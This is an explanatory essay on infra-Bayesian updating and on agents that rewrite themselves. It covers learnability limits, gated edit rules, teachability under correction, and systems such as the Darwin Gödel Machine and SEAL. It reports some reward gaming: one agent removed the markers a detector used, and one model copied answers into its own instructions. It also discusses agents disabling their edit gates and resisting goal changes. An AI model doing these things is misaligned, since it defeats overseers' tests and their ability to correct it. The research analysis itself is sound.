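A complete hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. No robot can have an exact complete hypothesis about the real world, because the world contains the robot itself and other agents at least as complicated. An incomplete hypothesis describes only part of the world. One example is the hypothesis that every second digit in a sequence comes from a fair coin, which leaves the other digits open. Infra-Bayesianism, which adamShimi credits to Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of how agents can learn when the exact truth isn't among their hypotheses. It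 represents an incomplete hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that fit the part the hypothesis describes.

For each plan, the agent works out the expected utility under every distribution in the set, without ranking the distributions by how likely they are, and takes the lowest figure. It then picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. If the true distribution is in the set, the chosen plan's expected utility will be at least that figure.

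Planning for the worst case doesn't have to paralyze an infra-Bayesian agent, even though a meteor might always be about to hit. The agent can have many incomplete hypotheses and give each an ordinary probability. If one of them predicts disaster whatever the agent does, it lowers the score of every plan by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses.

### What was at stake in the other branch

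Suppose one firm maintains all the crossings in the region. It has spent this year's money on either ferries or bridges, and the robot doesn't know which. Each morning a fair coin toss sends the robot to a bridge or a ferry. At the bridge it can cross, or take the road for the usual 4. At the ferry it has no choice.

| Firm spent its money on | Chance that the bridge holds | Value of crossing the bridge | Value of a ferry trip |
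|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | 0.85 | 1 | 10 |
| Bridges | 0.95 | 7 | 0 |

Before the toss, the robot plans what it will do if it is sent to the bridge. For example, if it plans to cross and the firm chose ferries, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5.

| Plan | Firm chose ferries | Firm chose bridges | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Take the road | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The robot plans to cross. Crossing works as a hedge, because it pays best when the ferry is at its worst.

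Then the coin sends the robot to the bridge. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' theorem to each distribution separately and ignore the ferry. Crossing is now worth 1 in the worst case and 7 in the best, and the road is worth 4, so the robot takes the road. It has dropped its plan, although it learned nothing about the firm from the toss and had made the plan for exactly this case. A robot that always updates like this can count on only 2 each morning, instead of 3.5.

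The infra-Bayesian rule keeps two things for each distribution. It keeps the probabilities m of what can still happen, without scaling them up to add to 1. It also keeps a number b, which is the contribution to expected utility of the branches that did not happen. The score of an act is then the lowest value, over all the distributions, of

Σ m(o) × U(o) + b

If the firm chose ferries, b is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The remaining probabilities are 0.425 that the bridge holds and 0.075 that it fails, so crossing comes to 4.25 − 3.75 + 5 = 5.5. If the firm chose bridges, b is 0 and crossing comes to 3.5. These figures match the morning's, so the robot keeps to its plan.

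An ordinary Bayesian agent does not need b because it has only one distribution. b would add the same amount to every option, and leaving the probabilities unscaled would shrink all differences between options in the same proportion. Neither affects which option is best. When an agent has several distributions, b can change which of them is the worst case.

Since b is made of utilities, the update depends on the robot's goals. Suppose a ferry trip were worth 5 no matter how the firm had spent its money. Then b would be 2.5 for both distributions. Crossing would score 3 at worst and the road 4.5, so the robot should take the road. Only the payoff of a trip the robot isn't making has changed, while the bridge and the evidence about it are the same. If the robot had a choice to make at the ferry, b would also depend on what it would have chosen there, and therefore on its policy.

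Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat worst-case choice as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. The morning plan assumes that the bookie picks before the coin toss, while a robot that forgets the ferry once it reaches the bridge lets him pick again afterwards. The firm spent its money long ago, so it makes little sense here to let the bookie pick again. The robot at the bridge therefore has a reason to consider the ferry, odd as that may seem.

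Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose another rule, which uses only the branch that happened, so payoffs on other branches can't affect the update. An agent that follows this rule has stable preferences, but it may care when it learns something.

### Is this motivated reasoning?

The infra-Bayesian robot crosses the bridge, which would normally take a credence of at least 0.9 that it will hold, even though the chance may be only 0.85. An observer could easily mistake this for wishful thinking, but the robot's hypothesis still contains both 0.85 and 0.95. If an engineer asked how likely the bridge was to hold, the robot should give that range, whatever the reward for taking the ferry. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker, by contrast, becomes more confident in the bridge when there is more to gain if it holds.

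Models and update rules that depend on goals differ in whether the goals may determine what an agent models, how it applies caution when it doesn't know the probabilities, or which claims it believes.

| Framework | May goals set what the agent models? | May they set how it applies caution? | May they set which claims it believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | The rule leaves this open | No | No |
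| Value-equivalent models | Yes | No | Only on points that don't affect the values |
| Feelings in categories | Yes, by grouping things | No | No, but a feeling can be evidence |
| Infra-Bayesian updating | The rule leaves this open | Yes | No |
| Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinking | The model leaves this open | No | Yes |

Only wishful thinking lets an agent believe a claim because it would be good if it were true. A value-equivalent model may contain false claims, but the agent doesn't benefit from their being false. They do no harm as long as the agent's goals stay the same and nobody else relies on them. If a rescue team asked the robot which bank to search, a made-up answer could do serious harm. A robot that reports its beliefs to people therefore needs to track which parts of its model it has checked only for their effect on its own payoffs.

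Kosoy's objection shows that beliefs and goals can mix without bias, but not that they have to. In the ferry example, a protected belief layer could store both distributions for both branches, and the planner could supply the utilities each time it made a choice. The difficulty is the memory this requires, since after ten coin tosses there are already 1,023 sequences that did not happen. The number b saves space by reducing all of them to their value, just as the robot's first model reduced both river banks to −50. It has the same weakness, because the robot can't work out the new b from the old one if the value of a ferry trip changes after the update.

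A number that mixes beliefs with payoffs is also a target for tampering. Suppose ferry trips are really worth 5 in either case, so the robot should take the road. A planner rewarded for every bridge crossed could record the trips' values as 10 and 0. The robot would then cross the bridge, even though it had no false beliefs about it and made no mistake in updating. To prevent this, a designer would have to protect the record of the payoffs as carefully as the beliefs.

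## What happens to learning when the learner can rewrite itself

A designer could protect every belief and payoff in the robot's memory and still leave the robot free to rewrite the program that forms new beliefs. A bad edit to that program would cause errors later, when the robot learned the wrong thing from new evidence.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when an agent that keeps making apparently useful changes to itself can still reliably learn from data. They first titled their paper *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* and later renamed it *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The 2016 theorems on self-modification left the agent's belief fixed, but the agent in this paper can change the kinds of rule it considers, its internal structure, its learning algorithm, the machine it runs on and the procedure that approves such changes. It makes any change that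 it can prove would immediately raise its utility.

### Capacity and the guarantee of learning

Suppose the robot has to predict from rust alone whether a bridge will hold. It picks the rule from some class of rules that best fits its records of past bridges. One simple class contains every rule that sets a cut-off for rust and gives one verdict below it and the other above.

The capacity of a class measures how many different patterns its rules can fit. Wang and colleagues use the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules with one cut-off can label two bridges in all four ways. They can't label three bridges, ordered by rust, as "holds, fails, holds", so their capacity is 2.

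A class is learnable, in the sense Wang and colleagues use, if a learner with enough records will probably find a rule almost as good as the best in the class, however the cases are distributed. The records must be independent samples of the cases the learner will meet later. If the class has capacity K, then with probability 1 − δ no rule's error on n records differs from its true error by more than

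c × √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where c is a constant. Take c as 1 and δ as 0.05. With 1,300 records and a capacity of 10, the difference is at most 0.1, so a rule that fits the records well will also predict well. With a capacity of 1,000 the limit is 0.88, and a good fit is almost worthless as evidence.

An agent that rewrites itself can move from one class of rules to another. By the theorem, the guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all rules the agent could reach through its own edits has finite capacity.

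If the capacity is finite, the formula applies to every rule in the reachable set at once, including whichever one the agent ends up with. The number and order of the edits therefore don't matter.

If the capacity is unlimited, then for any number of records m, there is some set of 2m bridges that the reachable rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of these bridges holds. The robot's records cover at most half of them, and it can only guess about the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of the 2m bridges wrong. This is true however large m is, even though one of the reachable rules is right about every bridge.

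The first version of the theorem limited the capacity of each class separately, which isn't enough. If a robot considers only one rule at a time, each of its classes has a capacity of 0. But if it can look at its records and then swap that rule for any other, it can still fit anything. The revised version therefore limits the capacity of all the reachable classes combined.

An agent can also lose the ability to learn by shrinking its memory. Rules of the form "fails at or above k tonnes", where k is any whole number, have a capacity of only 1. But a robot that cut its memory to eight states to save power could never tell more than eight weight limits apart, however much data it received.

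### When every step looks like a gain

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with polynomials. A rule with one cut-off is a polynomial of degree 1, a straight line that crosses zero once. A polynomial of degree k can cross zero up to k times, so the rule's output can switch up to k times as rust increases, and its capacity is k + 1.

Say the robot has records of ten bridges, all with different amounts of rust. Each time it raises the degree by one, it can still choose any of its old rules, along with some new ones, so its best fit can't get worse. At degree 9 it can fit all ten records perfectly, whatever they show. If half of all bridges held and rust had nothing to do with which ones, the robot would fit its records perfectly and still be wrong about new bridges half the time.

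Suppose the robot's utility also includes a tiny bonus for capacity, perhaps because its designers wanted it to be flexible. Degree 10 then scores slightly better than degree 9, and degree 11 better again. The robot can prove that each step is a gain, so it never stops. Wang and colleagues need the bonus only to prove that the agent is certain to keep going. Without it, the robot would stop at degree 9 for now, but ten more records could take it to degree 19, and its fit would be just as uninformative.

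The robot in this example ruins its own learning by trying to score well on the data it already has, even though it has no preference about whether the bridges hold.

One objection is that large neural networks often predict well despite their enormous capacity. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single network, but argue that the risk builds up when an agent repeatedly expands its capacity. This is plausible but they don't prove it. The theorem shows when an agent loses a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of cases, but an agent without that guarantee may still learn well from the cases it meets.

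### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept an edit only if the edit passes two gates. The first tests the old and new rules on held-out records, which the agent didn't use for training, and requires

new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is a safety margin. The old rule may look worse than it is by ε, and the new one better by the same amount, so a measured improvement of 2ε could be due to chance. An edit that passes the first gate has probably reduced the true error by at least τ. The second gate requires the new class to stay within a family of rules whose capacity is below a cap, which can rise as more data come in.

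The first gate, the test on held-out records, is reliable only with the second, the cap on capacity. Suppose the robot has 60 held-out records and tries 1,000 useless rules, each wrong half the time. By chance, the best-scoring rule will probably be wrong on only about 29 per cent of those records. The cap limits how much chance can lower the error rate, and ε allows for the remaining effect. The agent can then use the same records to test many edits, as long as it fixed the cap and the margin before looking at them.

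This safety takes a lot of data. With a cap of 10 and c at 1, the robot needs 5,200 held-out records to bring ε down to 0.05. If τ is 0.02, an edit must then reduce the measured error by 0.12. A robot whose true error is 0.30 would usually reject an edit that lowered it to 0.20.

An early version of the paper reports a test of the rule on artificial data. A program repeatedly raised the degree of a polynomial model, up to 30, using 150 training records and 60 held-out ones. The data were noisy, with 35 per cent of the labels flipped. Under the two-gate rule, the program accepted a few edits and then stopped, and its test loss levelled off. Programs that kept accepting edits did worse as the degree rose.

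This test had only five runs, and it may not show much about the capacity gate. The cap was 31, which is the capacity of a one-variable polynomial of degree 30. If the program counted capacity that way, the cap never blocked anything, and the result was due entirely to the held-out records.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

The same researchers applied this idea to human correction in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They call an agent teachable if it can still learn new information from people, including corrections and changed goals, after any series of edits its safeguards permit. An agent might lose this ability without performing any worse.

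Suppose the robot gives a bridge a 0.95 chance of holding, and an engineer tells it the chance is 0.5. If the robot moves halfway towards the engineer's figure, its credence falls to 0.725 and it takes the road. If it has edited its learning rule to move only a twentieth of the way, its credence falls to about 0.93 and it crosses the bridge. Tests on bridges it already judges well would not reveal the change.

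Wang and colleagues argue that agents could have a motive for such edits, because corrections can interfere with their goals. Good's theorem implies, though, that an agent that trusts the engineer has a reason to keep listening. The motive is strongest when the agent thinks the corrections are mistaken, or when they would change its goals. The 2016 theorems already implied that an agent would resist changes to its goals.

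In the paper's experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a simple model, not an agent with motives, on an artificial classification task. They either stopped training at a fixed budget or let it continue, and measured the amount of training by its "step mass", the sum of the sizes of all the learning steps.

| Training | Step mass | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Test loss minus training loss |
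|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 2.40 | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.030 ± 0.034 |
| Uncapped | 5.76 | 0.915 ± 0.005 | 0.370 ± 0.053 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |

The extra training left accuracy almost unchanged but nearly doubled the gap between test loss and training loss. Wang and colleagues then gave the same limited correction to the capped model, a model just past the budget, and the model with the most training. They measured how much each improved on correction data it had not been trained on.

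| Model | Step mass | Accuracy after correction | Gain from correction | Gain per unit of change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 2.40 | 0.6294 ± 0.0436 | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 |
| Just past the budget | 2.56 | 0.6270 ± 0.0436 | 0.0047 ± 0.0038 | 0.0748 ± 0.0505 |
| Uncapped | 5.76 | 0.6199 ± 0.0408 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

All three measures fall as training continues, as the theory predicts, but the effects are tiny. Correction gave the capped model about 5 more right answers per 1,000 and the uncapped model 4.4. That difference of 0.6 per 1,000 is less than a fifth of either error bar. Even the gap that doubled in the first table rose by only 0.028, which is smaller than both error bars (0.034 and 0.037).

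Wang and colleagues call this a toy study and rely on the consistent direction of the results. It shows at most that a model can become slightly harder to correct if it trains for too long. Earlier research they cite on continual learning provides better support. It found that deep networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience, though those networks didn't edit themselves either.

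To protect teachability, Wang and colleagues suggest regularly giving an agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes in response. They also suggest reserving some of its capacity for learning from correction and rejecting edits that make it too hard to correct.

None of this helps if the agent can edit the gate. A robot that must reduce its measured error by 0.12 could change the stored 0.12 to 0 and then accept one degree after another. Wang and colleagues want the gate to be somewhere the agent can't change it, for example on separate hardware or with people who approve each edit. A gate could also judge edits to its own code. It would reject a lower margin because that doesn't make any prediction more accurate, but this protects the gate only if every edit has to go through it.

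### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some AI systems already edit themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only when it could prove that the change would help. Practical systems can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent built around a language model. The agent studies logs of tasks it failed, chooses an improvement and edits its own code, including its tools, prompts and way of working. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code goes into an archive, and those with higher scores are more likely to produce the next generation. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and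 from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. The agents could not change the language model, the archive or the way the system picked parents.

This system has neither of Wang and colleagues' gates. The agents can write any Python program, so nothing caps their capacity, and they learn from failures on the same benchmark that scores them. Under the theorem, they aren't guaranteed to learn anything general. Yet their improvements also helped with other language models and other benchmarks. In 80 rounds, the system explored very little of what it could in principle have reached.

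The system did game one of its evaluations. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix agents that pretended to have used a tool. One agent had no access to the scoring function but got a perfect score by removing the markers that the function used to detect the pretense, against its instructions.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined how the system improved. If agents understood their failures, an edit should be especially likely to fix the failure that prompted it. In 145 edits from the public logs, edits fixed that failure 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for the agents' other failures. A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

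He then simulated the system with the same selection rules but random edits that had no effect on average. The best simulated agent typically reached 51 per cent, almost the same as the real one. As He points out, this shows only that selection could account for the rise. But it suggests that the benchmark and the archive, which the agents couldn't edit, may have contributed more than the agents' understanding of their own mistakes.

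In He's own experiments, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its written instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong and the right answer. This time the edits were directed. They fixed the question shown 52 per cent of the time and other failures 27 per cent of the time, but on average they lowered the overall score by 19 points. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because of their form, such as when the model ran out of space or left out the final answer line. Many of the edits had rewritten the instruction about length and format.

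In a second study, He put that instruction where the model couldn't change it, and the average loss shrank to a point or less. The two studies differed in other ways too, so the protection may not explain the smaller loss. In one of the 27 edits in the first study, the model also copied the correct answer into the instructions, although the prompt had told it not to.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes their edits. The language model and the evaluation stay fixed, and so does the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments. The agents improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, and the gains carried over to held-out tasks. They also developed persistent memory and ways of tracking their own performance. So agents selected only for their scores ended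 up keeping better evidence about what worked, as we would expect if accurate beliefs help them reach their goals.

Other systems edit different parts of themselves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent patches its own code as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a software problem.

### A model that writes its own lessons

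In all of these systems, the language model stays the same. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, which instead changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model reads a passage and writes training material about it, sometimes with settings for the training. After training on this material, it answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers. This raised its accuracy from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, and its material worked better than material written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

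SEAL comes closer than the coding agents to choosing its own beliefs, because it decides which sentences to learn from. But like other models rewarded for correct answers, it gains nothing from a convenient falsehood that makes it answer wrongly. This protects it only against falsehoods that affect its answers to the questions it is given, since writing a false sentence that no question touched on would not change its reward.

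A self-edit could in principle be any program, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, but SEAL allows only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights. The number of weights doesn't change, so SEAL's capacity is finite and it meets the condition of the learnability theorem. In practice, the theorem guarantees SEAL almost nothing. For one common type of network, Wang and colleagues bound capacity by a constant times the number of weights times the logarithm of that number. For eight billion weights, that is nearly 200 billion even if the constant is only 1, so a useful guarantee would take far more examples than anyone would collect for such a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved even though it doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

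### The cost of checking every edit

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a different pair of gates for agents that can edit their prompts, code, tools and organisation, but not their language model. The first gate requires an edit to help enough on tasks the agent used to fail. The second limits how much the edit may change results on tasks the agent used to get right.

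Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails, L the amount that improvement on those tasks adds to its overall score, and δ the largest average change allowed on the rest. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

If the robot fails 30 per cent of its deliveries and δ is 0.05, an edit could make it lose up to 0.035 on the others. L must therefore be more than 0.035 plus an allowance for measurement error.

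This rule stops working as the agent gets better, because there are fewer failures left to fix. It can't approve any edit once the agent's score reaches 1 − (1 − Z) × δ, less the allowance. For an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, with δ at 0.1 and an allowance of 0.01, that ceiling is 0.90, which the agent has already reached. Cai and colleagues avoid the ceiling by adding a second rule that measures how much each edit harms the old successes, instead of assuming the worst. But they prove that smaller gains take more tests to confirm. For a fixed failure rate, the worst-case number of tests grows at least tenfold when the distance from a perfect score shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

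Cai and colleagues tried strict checking on 288 proposed edits to an agent that solves data-science problems. Only two passed, and both also met the target on withheld tasks. On those tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of the edits met the target, depending on how the agent produced them, though the margins of error were wide. An edit could also meet the target and still make the agent worse, because the target allowed an average change of 0.5 on old successes and required a contribution of only 0.05 from old failures.

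One rejected edit is more convincing evidence that strict checking can reject useful changes. Its first results looked good, but 48 validation tasks were too few to rule out luck. Further tests showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the edit would have raised the agent's success rate on the separate tasks by at least 5.5 percentage points.

### What stays out of the agent's reach

| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed | Evidence on gaming |
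|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its code, tools and prompts | Language model, benchmark, archive, choice of parents | One agent removed the markers a detector needed |
| Hyperagents | The same, and how it proposes edits | Language model, evaluation and usually choice of parents | Gains carried over to held-out tasks |
| He's first study | Its written instructions | Language model, questions, scoring | One of 27 edits copied in an answer |
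| SEAL | Its training data and settings, and through them its weights | Training procedure, answer key | It can't change the answers that earn reward |
| Cai and colleagues' agents | Their prompts, code, tools and organisation | Language model, validation tasks and rule | Both accepted edits met the target on withheld tasks |

These designs let the agent choose much of how it thinks, including its methods, its memory and, in SEAL's case, its training data. But they consistently keep it from controlling the test of whether a change has worked. This protects much less than Demski proposed, because the test checks the results of the agent's beliefs without protecting the beliefs themselves.

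The smaller layer is easier to build, but it can't correct what it doesn't test. A false belief survives if it never affects a score, and an agent can become harder to correct without failing any benchmark task. Designers could add tests for both, but that would require more evaluation and cause more good edits to be rejected. Most of these systems also keep the language model fixed, so an agent can neither damage nor repair it. If the model has learned something false about bridges, the agent can write itself a note to allow for the error, but the error stays in the model.
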